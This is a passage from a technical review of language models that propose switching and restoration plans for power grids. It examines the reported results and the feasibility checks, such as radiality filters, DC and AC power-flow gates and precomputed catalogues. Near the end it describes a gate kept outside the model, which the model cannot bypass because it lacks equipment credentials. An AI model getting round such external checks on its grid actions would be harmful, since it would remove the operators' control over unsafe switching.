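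Next, it removes the open lines from the full list. The standard 33-bus feeder has 37 lines, so 32 remain closed, one fewer than the number of buses. Finally, it counts the connected parts and the loops. Tracing the lines by hand gives one connected part and no loops. Bus 8, for example, now gets power from bus 21, and bus 33 gets power through buses 9, 15, 16, 17 and 18. The answer therefore passes. In training, the software also compared the open lines with the optimizer's, which are not available in live use.

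These steps cover only the lowest levels of feasibility, which are whether the lines exist and whether the layout is radial. The filter runs no power flow, so it doesn't test whether a line is overloaded, whether voltages stay within their band or whether the energy loss falls. It also doesn't test the relay settings or whether each line to be opened has a switch. The simulated feeders had equal loads on their three phases, unlike real feeders.

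The answer also doesn't give the order of the switch operations. If the feeder starts in its standard layout, eight are needed: closing 8–21, 9–15, 12–22 and 18–33, and opening 7–8, 10–11, 14–15 and 32–33. A crew that opened 7–8 first would cut off buses 8 to 18.

### The model's own voltages as a check

Christou and colleagues write that the model "infers node voltages to validate the switch statuses". But the same model produces both the voltages and the switch settings, so an error in how it represents the network can make both wrong. An independent check would calculate the voltages for the proposed layout from the loads and impedances. The prompt contains no impedances for this calculation and no line ratings to compare the flows against.

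The voltages in the 33-bus answer look sensible. They all lie between 0.95 and 1.05 times the nominal value, and they fall from 0.9893 at bus 21 to 0.9846 at bus 8, 0.9829 at bus 9 and 0.9780 at bus 33, which fits the path the power now takes. But a model can learn that voltages fall with distance from the substation without being able to calculate how far they fall on a particular day.

The team also reports that the average error in the predicted voltages was almost zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the voltages on these feeders vary little. Replacing every voltage in the 33-bus answer with 0.985 would change them by only about 0.005 on average. An operator needs to know whether the weakest bus is at 0.955 or 0.945, and an average over all buses can hide that difference.

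Bernier and colleagues show that predicted voltages can be plausible but wrong. On a 14-bus network, their fine-tuned Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion parameters, kept 99.9% of its predicted voltages within the limits. But the power flowing in and out, calculated from those voltages, balanced within the permitted error at only 0.6% of the buses. A checker that tested only the voltage limits would have accepted nearly all of these predictions, even though they described a network that could not exist.

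Newer and much larger models also need a solver for this. *VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 150 multiple-choice questions about one eight-bus feeder, each with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The models scored between 41.3% and 49.3% without a solver and at least 97.3% with one. They answered questions about the layout fairly well unaided, and the solver helped most with voltages, losses and flows.

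### Speed compared with conventional methods

*LLM4DistReconfig* claims in its abstract that the model takes much less computing time than classical algorithms, but the timings in its appendix mostly show the opposite. The model took about 36 seconds per answer on the 33-bus feeder, 53 on the 69-bus feeder and 70 on the 84-bus feeder. A conventional stochastic algorithm took about 5, 17 and 34 seconds on a personal computer. On the 136-bus feeder, the model took 216 seconds and the algorithm 220, but more than a third of the model's answers were improper. Other conventional methods took between 0.14 and 647 seconds on the 33-bus feeder, so the model is faster than some of them.

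The model answers in forty seconds, which is fast enough for near-real-time use, but the conventional algorithm is faster. Christou and colleagues justify the extra time by pointing out that the model also reports voltages and losses. However, a power flow program would calculate these from the network equations, and an operator would have to run one anyway to check the model's answer. It is therefore unclear whether this task needs a language model.

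### Error rates of current models

Without fine-tuning, the small models of 2023 and 2024 could not do the task. They replied with general advice or computer code, and Llama 2 described software for managing user accounts. General models have improved a great deal since. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, November 2026) tested ten of them without tools, and GPT-5.4 did best. It answered 9 of 10 questions about a network's layout correctly when the question listed the connections, and 19 of 30 when it had to recall a standard test network. It did worse at finding violations of voltage, loading and generator limits, with 25 of 40 correct. This suggests that a good model given the list of lines will make few structural errors on a small network but will often miss limit violations.

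Language models have more difficulty with larger networks. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly open models on tasks such as finding the loop-free set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight, which resembles the search for a radial layout. Most models scored below 50% once the networks had more than 120 points.

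Models that can write and run programs do much better. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) sets 41 small engineering tasks, including switching after the loss of a line and restoring supply after a fault. Software agents running GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5 each gave feasible answers to 40 of the 41 published tasks and to all 41 newly generated ones. The networks had only a few buses and the checks used simplified equations, so the result shows that these agents can apply the methods but is weaker evidence of how they would perform on a real feeder.

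The most direct test of switching proposals is *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, October 2026), which had five smaller open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, restore supply on simulated feeders after a fault. The models could request reports and try out switches before acting. In at least half of its runs, each model matched the best plan from the researchers' search. Moving the normally open points made no consistent difference, which is more encouraging than the results for fine-tuned models on unfamiliar networks.

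Still, the models made between 0.16 and 0.21 unsafe proposals per run. Whenever a model proposed closing a tie switch, a gate checked whether this would create a loop or a connection to the fault, and ran an AC power flow to check for overloads and bad voltages. The researchers then simulated the 15,706 actions that the gate had rejected and found that 96.4% would have caused a physical violation. The most common violation was an overloaded line or transformer (8,165 cases), typically because a tie switch moved customers onto a neighbouring feeder that was already heavily loaded. The filter in LLM4DistReconfig would pass such an action as long as the layout stayed radial.

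## Line switching during wildfire shutoffs: plans that pass simple checks and fail the full power flow

Transmission networks are meant to have loops, so checking for a radial layout is no use. The useful check that needs the least computation is a DC power flow. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, used DC calculations to train GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, for switching during wildfire shutoffs. The lines that the utility has shut off stay open, and the model may propose opening up to three more. Even on a network that has just lost several lines, opening a weak path can let more power through, as in the example from Lehmann and colleagues, so that fewer customers lose supply.

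### Training answers from a DC optimizer

The training answers come from an optimizer that solves each shutoff with the DC equations. It chooses the generator outputs P_g, the load sᵢ to cut off at each bus and the lines to open, so as to minimize

Σ c_g P_g + γ Σ sᵢ

where c_g is the cost of power from generator g and γ is the penalty for each megawatt cut off. Generators must stay within their limits, and power must balance at every bus. The flow fₑ on each line must satisfy

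−Sₑξₑzₑ ≤ fₑ ≤ Sₑξₑzₑ

where Sₑ is the line's rating, ξₑ is 0 if the utility has shut the line off and 1 otherwise, and zₑ is 0 if the plan opens the line and 1 otherwise. If either is 0, the line carries nothing. The switching budget, Σ ξₑ(1 − zₑ) ≤ 3, counts only the lines that the plan opens.

The printed equations mistakenly require fₑ = Bₑ(θ₁ − θ₂) on every line, including open ones. Because an open line carries no flow, this would force the buses at its ends to have the same voltage angle. Opening a line would then only add a constraint and could never lower the cost. The paper's sample answer opens three lines, so the code presumably drops the equation for open lines, as *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk* (2025) does in its shutoff model.

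The test network has 118 buses and 186 lines, so at most about 1.07 million plans open three or fewer lines. A computer testing a thousand plans a second would test them all in 18 minutes. Chehade and Zhu argue that optimization can be too slow under time pressure and that a trained model avoids this, but they report no solution times for either method.

### The action format and supervised fine-tuning

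The prompt summarizes the shutoff in text, giving the size of the network, the number of lines shut off and the budget. It also lists the lines in each of nine corridors (groups of neighbouring lines) and marks which of those lines the plan may open. It leaves out numerical parameters such as loads and ratings, so the model has no data for calculating the power flow. The scenarios, as described, differ only in which lines are off, so the model can learn which openings tend to go with which shutoffs on this network.

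The answer has to follow a restricted format, for example

open(S3:21); open(S7:98); open(131)

which opens line 21 in corridor 3, line 98 in corridor 7 and line 131, which is in no corridor. If the optimizer opened nothing, the answer is "do_nothing".

Supervised fine-tuning makes the optimizer's answers more probable by minimizing −Σ log p(answer | summary) over the training examples. This loss depends only on the probability of the optimizer's answer, so if the model gives that answer a 70% chance, the loss is the same whether the other 30% goes to a harmless plan or to one that blacks out a town.

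### Preference training on voltages

The DC answers contain no information about voltages, so Chehade and Zhu added a second stage, called direct preference optimization. They sampled several plans per scenario from the fine-tuned model, ran an AC power flow on each and calculated a voltage penalty:

V_pen = κ Σ (max{|Vᵢ − 1| − d, 0})ᵖ

Here Vᵢ is the voltage at bus i as a fraction of its nominal value, d is the deviation allowed without penalty, κ sets the scale, and p is 1 or 2, with 2 giving large deviations more weight. A plan whose power flow does not converge gets a large fixed penalty. Two plans for the same scenario form a training pair if their penalties differ enough. The team collected 440 pairs.

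For each pair, training minimizes

−log σ(β[Δ − Δ_ref])

where Δ is the log-probability of the better plan minus that of the worse one, Δ_ref is the same difference before this stage, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β is 0.1. If the model first gives the better plan a 10% chance and the worse one 20%, and training swaps the two, the bracket rises from 0 to 1.39 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. The AC results affect the model only through this training. When it answers a new prompt, it still calculates no voltages.

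With the settings used in the experiments (d = 0, p = 1 and κ = 1), the penalty is also a poor measure of safety, because it adds up every bus's distance from the nominal voltage. A plan that puts all 118 buses at 0.994 has a penalty of 0.71, while a plan that puts 117 buses at 0.996 and the other at 0.90 has a penalty of 0.57. Training would therefore favour the second plan, even though one of its buses is far below the usual limit of 0.95. With d = 0.05, the first plan would have no penalty and the second would have a penalty of 0.05, so training would favour the first.

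### Staged checks and choosing among several plans

Before anyone uses a plan, a program checks it in stages. It first tests whether the text follows the format, then whether every line the plan names can still be opened after the shutoff and whether the plan stays within the budget. For the sample answer, this means that line 98 must still be in service and that three openings are allowed. The program then tests DC feasibility, optionally followed by an AC power flow.

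The DC stage may reject very few plans. If it uses the same optimization as the training, almost any layout passes, because the optimizer can cut off load until the flows fit. A very bad plan then differs from a good one only in its objective value.

A single sampled answer may be malformed or poor, so Chehade and Zhu propose best-of-N selection, which samples N plans, discards those that fail a check and keeps the one with the best score. The score can be the DC cost, the voltage penalty or a weighted sum of the two. The method needs no further training.

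How much best-of-N sampling helps depends on why plans fail. If each plan had an independent one-in-15 chance of failing, five plans would all fail only once in about 760,000 tries. But the plans come from the same model and the same summary, so their failures are probably related. If the model always fails on the same two shutoffs out of 30, extra samples don't help. The paper reports no results for best-of-N, so it is unclear which case is closer. If the program skips the AC stage and picks the plan with the lowest DC cost, more samples also increase the risk of picking a plan whose cost looks low only because of what the DC equations leave out.

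### When doing nothing is unsafe

If no plan passes, the program falls back on "a safe default (e.g., doing nothing)". Doing nothing means that the lines already shut off stay open and the operator opens no others. This is safe only if the network is within its limits after the shutoff. In the earlier example of a town supplied by three lines, shutting off two would leave 180 MW on a line rated at 100 MW, so doing nothing could black out the town.

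Doing nothing can also cause harm over a longer period. *Dynamic Transmission Line Switching Amidst Wildfire-Prone Weather Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2025) simulated 24 hours of wildfire risk and found that far more customers lost power if the operator never switched lines, or switched them only once at the start, than if the operator kept switching lines as the fire developed.

The fallback should therefore go through the same checks as any other plan. But if the network is already overloaded, a strict gate can block an improvement. It would reject a plan that reduces the flow on the 100 MW line from 180 to 120 MW, because 120 MW is still over the limit, and the line would stay at 180 MW. A checker for emergencies has to compare each plan with the present state as well as with the limits, and it needs a prepared fallback, such as a list of loads to disconnect.

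### Results on the 118-bus network

Chehade and Zhu split 200 shutoff scenarios between training and testing. They evaluated the language model before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, and compared all three versions with a small neural network that had one hidden layer of 512 units and was trained on the same supervised data. A failure means that the AC power flow did not converge.

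| Proposer | AC power flow failures |
|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 6.7% |
| After preference training | 6.7% |
| Small neural network | 3.3% |

Training the model to imitate DC answers produced all of its large improvement over the untrained model. Preference training did not lower the failure rate, even though it gave the highest penalty to plans for which the full power flow did not converge.

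The other differences are too small to mean much. The paper doesn't give the size of the test set, but the percentages fit 15, 2, 2 and 1 failures out of 30. If so, the neural network beat the trained language models by one scenario, and two failures in 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1% to 22%. The neural network also had a low median DC cost, although its costs varied more and were occasionally high. A simpler method did about as well as the language model here, as the conventional algorithm did for distribution feeders.

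Chehade and Zhu don't report how often the AC power flow fails when the operator opens no extra lines, or how often it fails for the optimizer's own plans. Without the first figure, readers can't tell whether the proposed openings or the shutoffs themselves caused the remaining failures.

Preference training gave a lower median voltage penalty than supervised fine-tuning or the neural network. However, Chehade and Zhu compared voltages only in scenarios where the power flow converged for all three methods' plans. This leaves out the worst failures, which are likely to occur in the most stressed scenarios. If one method's plan leads to a voltage collapse and the others' plans do not, the comparison doesn't count that failure against the method. A fairer comparison would give each failure the large penalty used in training, or report the share of all scenarios in which every voltage is within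 its limits. Even among the scenarios that converged, some plans from every method had high penalties.

### Why a DC-feasible plan can fail the AC check

*Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (Baker, 2019) proves that the generator outputs from a DC optimization never satisfy the AC equations. In the DC model, the power entering one end of each line equals the power leaving the other, so total generation equals total load. Real lines lose some power as heat, so generation has to exceed load.

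Operators can tolerate this failure because they can correct the generator outputs. Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility*, estimated the smallest correction needed on a set of standard test networks. On average, generators making up 15.6% of total capacity had to change their output, and the final cost was 1.10% above the AC optimum.

A switching action is harder to correct, since nobody can open a line slightly less. Suppose that a town lies at the end of two identical long lines, each rated to carry its whole demand P. The power station holds its own voltage at the nominal value, the lines have no resistance, and the town draws no reactive power. In the DC model, the angle difference between the station and the town is xP, where x = 1/B is the reactance of the two lines together. This always has an answer. In the AC model, combining the equations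 for real and reactive power gives an equation for the town's voltage V:

V⁴ − V² + (xP)² = 0

The AC equation for the town's voltage has a solution only if xP is at most 0.5. With both lines closed and xP = 0.3, the voltage is 0.95. Opening one line doubles x, so xP becomes 0.6. The remaining line is still within its rating and the action passes the DC check, but no voltage in the town satisfies the AC equation, and on a real network the voltage would collapse.

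Similar failures occur on larger test networks. *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (Morsy, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) used a DC optimizer to plan switching inside substations on ten heavily loaded networks. On two of them, with 118 and 162 buses, there was no AC-feasible way to carry out the plan. On a third, the plan cost 0.3% more than doing nothing. When the team added an AC check and barred the optimizer from repeating a rejected layout or sequence, it took an hour on a laptop to find a feasible plan for the 118-bus network that saved 18.4%.

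An AC check can be much faster than that. In *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rank lines by how much opening them might save. Their search accepts an opening only if a full AC optimization finds a feasible and cheaper operating point. On another heavily loaded version of the 118-bus network, the DC optimizer's plan opened one line and was not AC-feasible. Within 50 seconds, their best search found the optimal plan, which also opens one line and saves 4.74%. In the same time, it found five openings on a synthetic Texas network with 2,000 buses. These searches ran on powerful graphics processors, but each solved many AC problems. Checking a single plan on 118 buses takes far less computation, so there is little reason to leave the AC stage optional.

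### When the calculation does not converge

Solvers for the AC equations mostly use Newton's method, which replaces the equations with a linear approximation at the current guess and solves it to get the next guess. With w = V², the town's equation becomes w² − w + (xP)² = 0. If xP is 0.4 and the first guess is w = 1, the next guesses are 0.84 and 0.802, and they soon settle at the solution, 0.8. If the first guess is w = 0.5, the approximation is a flat line that never reaches zero, so the method fails immediately even though a solution exists. If xP is 0.6, the guesses are 1, 0.64, 0.18, 0.51 and −5.66, and they never settle because the equation has no real solution. In both failures, the operator sees only that the calculation did not converge.

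Researchers disagree about how strongly a solver's failure to converge indicates that the power flow has no solution. Molzahn, Lesieutre and DeMarco (2012), in *A Sufficient Condition for Power Flow Insolvability*, call the failure of a commercial solver "far from a reliable indication that no solution exists". *An Sℓ1LP-Active Set Approach for Feasibility Restoration in Power Systems* (2014) agrees that no known variant of Newton's method reliably detects the absence of a solution, but treats failure from a reasonable first guess as strong evidence that none exists. Under either view, non-convergence can be used as a warning. Solvers also tend to have difficulty as a network approaches the most load it can carry, according to *PFΔ* (2025), so even when a solution exists, non-convergence may mean that the network has little margin.

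Control rooms already act when a power flow calculation fails to solve. *Power Operations Bulletin # 1141* (2024), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers a case in which the calculation for the simulated loss of a grid element has no solution and the margin for power flowing into Houston is low. Operators then activate a limit on that flow so that the calculation will solve.

A gate should block a plan whose power flow does not converge, but the software can retry from other starting guesses, such as the voltages before the switching. It can also use Molzahn and colleagues' test, which sometimes proves that no solution exists. The test calculates a lower bound on the voltages that the power stations would have to hold for the equations to have a solution. In the town with xP = 0.6, the station would need to hold at least 1.095 times its nominal voltage, but it holds 1, so there is no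 solution. If the bound had been below 1, the test would have been inconclusive.

Even a plan that converges can break a limit. For xP = 0.4, the town's voltage is too low at 0.89, but Chehade and Zhu would count the plan as a success because the power flow converges. Their failure rates therefore don't measure how many plans break a voltage limit or overload a line in the AC calculation.

### Limits left unchecked

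Chehade and Zhu did not check N-1 security, stability or protection. N-1 security matters especially here because the plan opens as many as three more lines on a network already missing several, in weather that makes faults on the remaining lines more likely. Morsy and colleagues and Huang and colleagues also left out N-1 security and stability.

The answers also lack a meaningful order for opening the lines. The restricted format sorts the actions by their text, so an operator who followed the listed order might pass through an unsafe layout. Morsy and colleagues give an example of a five-bus network where the operator has to change both the generator outputs and the layout. Changing the generators first loads one line to 112% of its rating, and switching first loads another to 105%. The safe way is to change the generator outputs partway, switch, and then finish changing them.

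The evidence is also limited to one test network and 200 scenarios. In a real shutoff, some lines may already be out for maintenance, and loads may differ between a hot afternoon and a cool night, but the prompt does not include loads.

### PowerAtlas and training for feasibility

A later project put feasibility more directly into the training. In *PowerAtlas*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to schedule computing jobs at four data centres and generator output on a 73-bus network. The task involved no switching. Training began with supervised learning on an optimizer's answers. The software then sampled groups of schedules, scored each for cost and violations, and made the better ones in each group more probable.

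Average violations fell by 89% to 98% compared with the untrained models, but no trained model produced a schedule that passed every hourly check in any of its 40 cases. The reward rises as violations shrink, so a model can get most of it with schedules that are all slightly infeasible, and a gate would reject all of them. The scoring during training was also looser. It compared total generation with total demand, while the final checks ran a DC power flow for each hour. The final checks still left out AC voltages and limits on how fast generators can change their output.

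A conventional solver with a 20-second limit passed the hourly checks in up to 40 of 40 cases. The trained models averaged between 18 and 57 seconds.

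## LARA: choosing only from actions checked in advance

In *LARA* (Warrier, Huang and colleagues, 2026), software first computes a catalogue of allowed options, and the language model chooses from it. In the systems covered so far, by contrast, software checks an action after the model proposes it. *LARA* applies its approach to distribution feeders after a storm, when a utility has to send out repair crews, place mobile power sources (generators or batteries on trucks) and close switches to reconnect customers.

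### Building the catalogue

Time moves in five-minute steps, and the aim is to maximize

Σₜ Σₙ PₙWₙ

where the inner sum covers every load n that has power at step t, Pₙ is its demand and Wₙ is its priority, from 1 to 10. A 100 kW load with priority 10 adds 1,000 to the score for every step it has supply, so restoring it early matters.

At each decision point, the software lists two kinds of option. For every crew and damaged line, it gives the travel time, the repair time with one crew or two, and an estimate of the benefit. For every mobile source and island (here, a group of buses cut off from the substation), it finds the nearest valid connection point and lists the combinations of loads that the source can supply. A combination has to satisfy

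ΣP ≤ P_max and √((ΣP)² + (ΣQ)²) ≤ S_max

where Q is reactive power and S_max is the source's limit on real and reactive power combined. Suppose that a source can deliver 300 kW and 300 kVA, and two loads together draw 270 kW and 150 kvar. They pass the first test, but the square root comes to 309 kVA, so the pair stays out of the catalogue.

The model receives the catalogue as text, along with the feeder's layout, the damage and the positions of the crews and sources. It might propose sending crew 1 to damage point 2 and connecting source 1 at bus 5 to supply buses 5 and 6. The simulator then checks every identifier in the proposal against the catalogue. Warrier and colleagues never saw a model propose anything outside the catalogue, so their experiments provide little evidence of how well this check works.

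In the main experiments, the model writes three plans. The simulator runs each one forward until a crew or source needs a new task, and keeps the plan with the highest score.

### How the simulator chooses the switches

The simulator, not the language model, chooses which switches to close, and it closes them before the model plans. It uses a greedy procedure, which takes the best single move each time without looking further ahead. For every open switch, it checks whether closing it would create a loop, which happens if the two ends are already connected. For each switch that passes, it traces the network outwards from the substation and adds up the demand, weighted by priority, that would regain power. It closes the switch that would restore the most weighted demand, then repeats the process until no switch would restore any more.

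In the five-bus ring with line 3–4 normally open, suppose a tree brings down line 1–2. Buses 2 and 3 lose power, but bus 4 keeps it. The ends of line 3–4 are therefore in separate parts of the network, so closing the line is allowed. If bus 2 draws 100 kW with priority 2 and bus 3 draws 50 kW with priority 10, the gain is 100 × 2 + 50 × 10 = 700, and the simulator closes the switch.

Once the crew repairs line 1–2, putting it back in service would complete the ring, so someone has to open another line first. But LARA's switching actions only close switches, and the paper doesn't explain how the feeder stays radial at this point. An earlier optimizer for the same kind of problem does include opening. In the 33-bus example in *Resilient Disaster Recovery Logistics of Distribution Systems* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the plan opens line 28–29 when a repaired line returns to service, to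 avoid a loop.

### Results on 13 and 33 buses

Warrier and colleagues tested LARA on 50 random scenarios on a 13-bus feeder, with two to five faults, two crews and one mobile source. They also ran ten scenarios on the 33-bus feeder that Christou and colleagues used, with six to eight faults, two crews and two sources. The main model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They compared LARA with an optimizer limited to one hour, a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulator) and a simple rule that sends each crew to the nearest damage.

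| Feeder | Method | Score, optimizer = 100% | Steps to full supply | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses | LARA | 95.6% | 8.3 | 5.2 s |
| 13 buses | Optimizer | 100% | 4.4 | 5 s |
| 13 buses | Reinforcement learning | 94.5% | 6.5 | 0.5 s |
| 13 buses | Nearest damage | 58.2% | 12.9 | under 1 s |
| 33 buses | LARA | 113.0% | 12.1 | 18.1 s |
| 33 buses | Optimizer | 100% | 14.6 | 58.8 min |
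| 33 buses | Reinforcement learning | 75.2% | 22.5 | 0.5 s |
| 33 buses | Nearest damage | 15.0% | 29.6 | under 1 s |

On the small feeder, there is no reason to use the language model, because the optimizer took the same time, scored higher and restored full supply in about 22 minutes of simulated time instead of 41.

LARA's score of 113% on the larger feeder compares its plans with the best ones the optimizer found within its one-hour limit, which may not be the best possible. The optimizer finished in only one of the ten scenarios. If the true optimum in one of the other nine is 1,200 and the optimizer has reached 1,000, a plan worth 1,130 scores 113% but is still 6% below the optimum. The score is also an average of ratios, so one very poor optimizer plan can raise it a lot. Nine scenarios at about 103% and one at 200% would give the same 113%, and the paper doesn't report the spread.

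The reported result probably understates how well reinforcement learning can perform, because the training reward differed from the evaluation score. The training reward counted each load once, when it regained power, with a discount of 1% per step. The evaluation counts a load at every step while it has power. Restoring a load at step 20 instead of step 1 therefore reduced its training reward by only 17%, but would lower its evaluation score over 30 steps by 63%.

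Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar scores on 13 buses, at 97.9% and 96.0%. On 33 buses, they scored 96.8% and 103.3%, below Llama, and took 100 and 121 seconds per decision. All three models are well behind those of late 2026, and with ten scenarios their ranking may be partly due to chance. Choosing among several plans seems to help on the larger feeder, where Llama scored 103.8% with one plan, 113.0% with three and 112.7% with five.

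### Zero violations of which limits?

Warrier and colleagues report zero violations of the constraints in their simulator, which rule out loops, mobile sources exceeding their power or energy limits, and crews or trucks arriving sooner than they could travel. The paper acknowledges that the simulator has no voltage limits or line ratings, so a plan could overload a line and still count as free of violations.

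These limits can matter on this feeder. Lei and colleagues' optimizer includes them in linearized form. In their example with eight damaged lines, a low voltage at bus 16 and a heavy flow on line 24–25 kept buses 20 and 28 without power for three hours after the rest of their area had rejoined the main grid. LARA's simulator would not have required this delay.

Warrier and colleagues say voltage and line limits would be straightforward to add, since they would only rule out some combinations of loads. That may be true for the mobile sources, but the greedy switching would also need to change. At present, the order in which it closes switches hardly matters, because each loop-free closure just adds customers. With a limit, the order can matter. For example, if the neighbouring feeder has 1,000 kW to spare and three groups of customers with equal priority need 900, 500 and 500 kW, greedy switching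 without the limit connects all three and overloads the feeder by 900 kW. A greedy procedure that respects the limit connects the 900 kW group and then has to stop, although the two smaller groups would have used the full 1,000 kW.

The simulator also treats a damaged line as a gap in the network. On a real feeder, a fallen conductor may still be attached at one end, and closing a switch upstream would feed the fault. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's gate tests for a connection to the fault, but LARA's loop check does not. The catalogue also does not record clearances for the crews, who are working on the lines while the simulator closes switches around them.

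### What a catalogue costs

A catalogue excludes invented equipment and any option that fails the checks, but it can also exclude good options. LARA lists only the nearest connection point for each mobile source, even if a point further along the island would support the voltage better. It could list more points, but each would add load combinations to consider, and an island with ten loads already has 1,023 at a single point.

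Ranking the options to shorten the list has its own risks. Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, had GPT-5.4 plan restoration from a shortlist of actions, including tie switches. The ranking score is

S = 0.40 O + 0.25 U + 0.35 C

where O is the load restored immediately, weighted by priority, U is the load that the action brings within reach, and C is 1 if the action restores a critical load and 0 otherwise. Restoring a critical load with a weighted value of 0.1 scores 0.39. Repairing a line that brings a load of 1.0 within reach scores 0.25, so a short enough list would omit the repair, and the model could not choose it.

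Entries also go out of date. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) uses a catalogue of 252,094 substation layouts for part of the Dutch transmission grid, with line loadings calculated for each hour of one day. With the standard layout, the worst line loading in the N-1 check was 100% of the rating in one hour and 144% five hours later, so a layout that passes at first can become unsafe the same day. Because the loadings come from forecasts, an entry can be wrong even for its own hour. LARA reduces this problem by rebuilding its catalogue at every decision point. But it then follows its plan until a crew or source becomes idle. That can take several steps, and a second tree may fall in the meantime. A gate would need to check each action again just before execution.

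Finally, two entries can be safe on their own but unsafe together. In the example of the neighbouring feeder, the feeder can take another 900 kW or another 500 kW, but connecting both overloads it by 400 kW. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves something similar for AI systems in general, that components that cannot reach a forbidden outcome alone may reach it in combination. Listing every safe combination in advance soon becomes impractical, since 100 actions form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

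LARA handles loops by recalculating after each closure, and its simulated runs apply the mobile sources' limits to the whole plan. Chowdhury and Li go further by simulating each plan and running an AC power flow after every action to check voltages and line loadings. They carry out only the first action before planning again. However, they describe no loop check, so a closure that forms a loop could pass.

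### Whether the task needs a language model

The main argument for LARA is speed. Warrier and colleagues give the optimizer an hour on 33 buses, when a decision is due every five minutes. But Lei and colleagues, whose method they drew on, solved a 33-bus example in 2.26 seconds on an ordinary computer. That example had eight damaged lines, two crews and two mobile sources, much like LARA's scenarios. Lei and colleagues used preprocessing to select the repairs needed to restore every load and pick one connection point per island. Without it, the solver took 66 seconds. The two problems differ in their time steps and random details, and Warrier and colleagues don't say whether they used any preprocessing. Still, the hour seems to be due more to how they set up the optimizer than to the difficulty of the task.

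Speed is a stronger argument for LARA on larger feeders. Lei and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for a 123-bus network with 20 damaged lines. However, LARA has no results on a network of this size, and some optimizers can produce a usable plan early and then improve it. *Repair and Resource Scheduling in Unbalanced Distribution Systems using Neighborhood Search* (2018) describes one that repeatedly frees a few repairs from the current schedule and optimizes them again. This neighbourhood search found the best plan for 14 damaged lines on 123 buses in under 12 minutes, while a standard solver needed four hours to confirm that the plan was optimal. On an 8,500-bus feeder, the search had a first plan after 15 minutes.

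Simple rules do badly in LARA's tests, but sending crews to the nearest damage is a weak rule to compare against. The neighbourhood-search study also tested a schedule based on utilities' usual priorities, which was 15% worse than the optimum on the 123-bus case. A fairer test of the language model would give another program the same catalogue. Two crews and eight damaged lines allow 81 assignments, counting idle crews. If each of two mobile sources has 20 options or can stay idle, there are 35,721 plans. At a thousand simulations a second, a computer could try them all in 36 seconds and find the plan with the best short-run score, the same score LARA uses to choose among its three plans. The model might still choose plans that work better after the short simulation ends, but Warrier and colleagues did not test this.

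Chowdhury and Li compared their system of several GPT-5.4 agents with tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in the simulator without a language model. With ten actions on a 33-bus network, the agents restored a weighted load of 2.82 and tree search restored 2.73. The agents restored more in all six combinations of network and number of actions, with the largest gap on a 118-bus network (3.23 against 2.47). A version that did all the reasoning in one call to the same model restored only 2.55 on the 33-bus network, and it restored less than tree search in all six combinations. The full system took between 9 and 48 minutes per scenario, or roughly one to three minutes per action.

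Groeneveld and colleagues' exact algorithm searched a catalogue of whole layouts in under three minutes, once the loadings were available, and found day-long plans with no overloads in the DC N-1 check. An evolutionary search, which improves plans by recombining and randomly altering them, found none in the same catalogue in 30 minutes. An inexact proposer, such as a language model, may therefore miss good plans even when the catalogue contains them.

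Reinforcement learning makes decisions fastest, but its training is slow and its proposals also need checking. Jacob, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks*, trained a program for outages on a 123-bus feeder in five consecutive jobs of up to 48 hours each. The trained program took 0.02 seconds per decision on a laptop, but voltage violations remained and nothing strictly enforced a radial layout. Language models and optimizers both avoid this training, which is an advantage for a utility whose feeders keep changing. In the wildfire shutoffs, even a small neural network did about as well as the fine-tuned language model.

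LARA lets operators change travel routes, repair times and power limits during the restoration, for example when a crew radios after a storm that a bridge is closed or that a repair will take three hours instead of one. The software then recomputes the affected entries and the model plans again. The neighbourhood search takes in new repair times every 15 minutes and continues from its current plan, which makes it a counterexample to Warrier and colleagues' claim that optimizers, unlike LARA, must start again from scratch.

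Optimizers need the update as numbers, and a language model could translate the crew's words into them without having to choose the plan. This creates a new way to fail, because if the model marks the wrong bridge as closed, the software will build a catalogue consistent with that error, and every identifier will pass validation. Warrier and colleagues report no test of such updates. A utility could run one without operating the grid by giving a model recorded radio messages and counting how often it produces the correct change to the data.

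## Grid-Agent and TwinGridShield: simulation inside the agent and outside it

In LARA, software computes the permitted options before the language model chooses. Grid-Agent and TwinGridShield instead let the model propose an action freely, then simulate it on a copy of the network. Grid-Agent runs the simulation inside the same program as the model, which uses the results to improve its plan. TwinGridShield runs it in a separate gate. The model cannot bypass this gate because it has no credentials for the equipment.

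### One cycle of Grid-Agent

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that removes three kinds of violation from a simulated network: voltages outside the permitted band, overloaded lines and buses without supply. It can open and close switches, add batteries and cut customers' demand. Five components, which the paper calls agents, work in turn.

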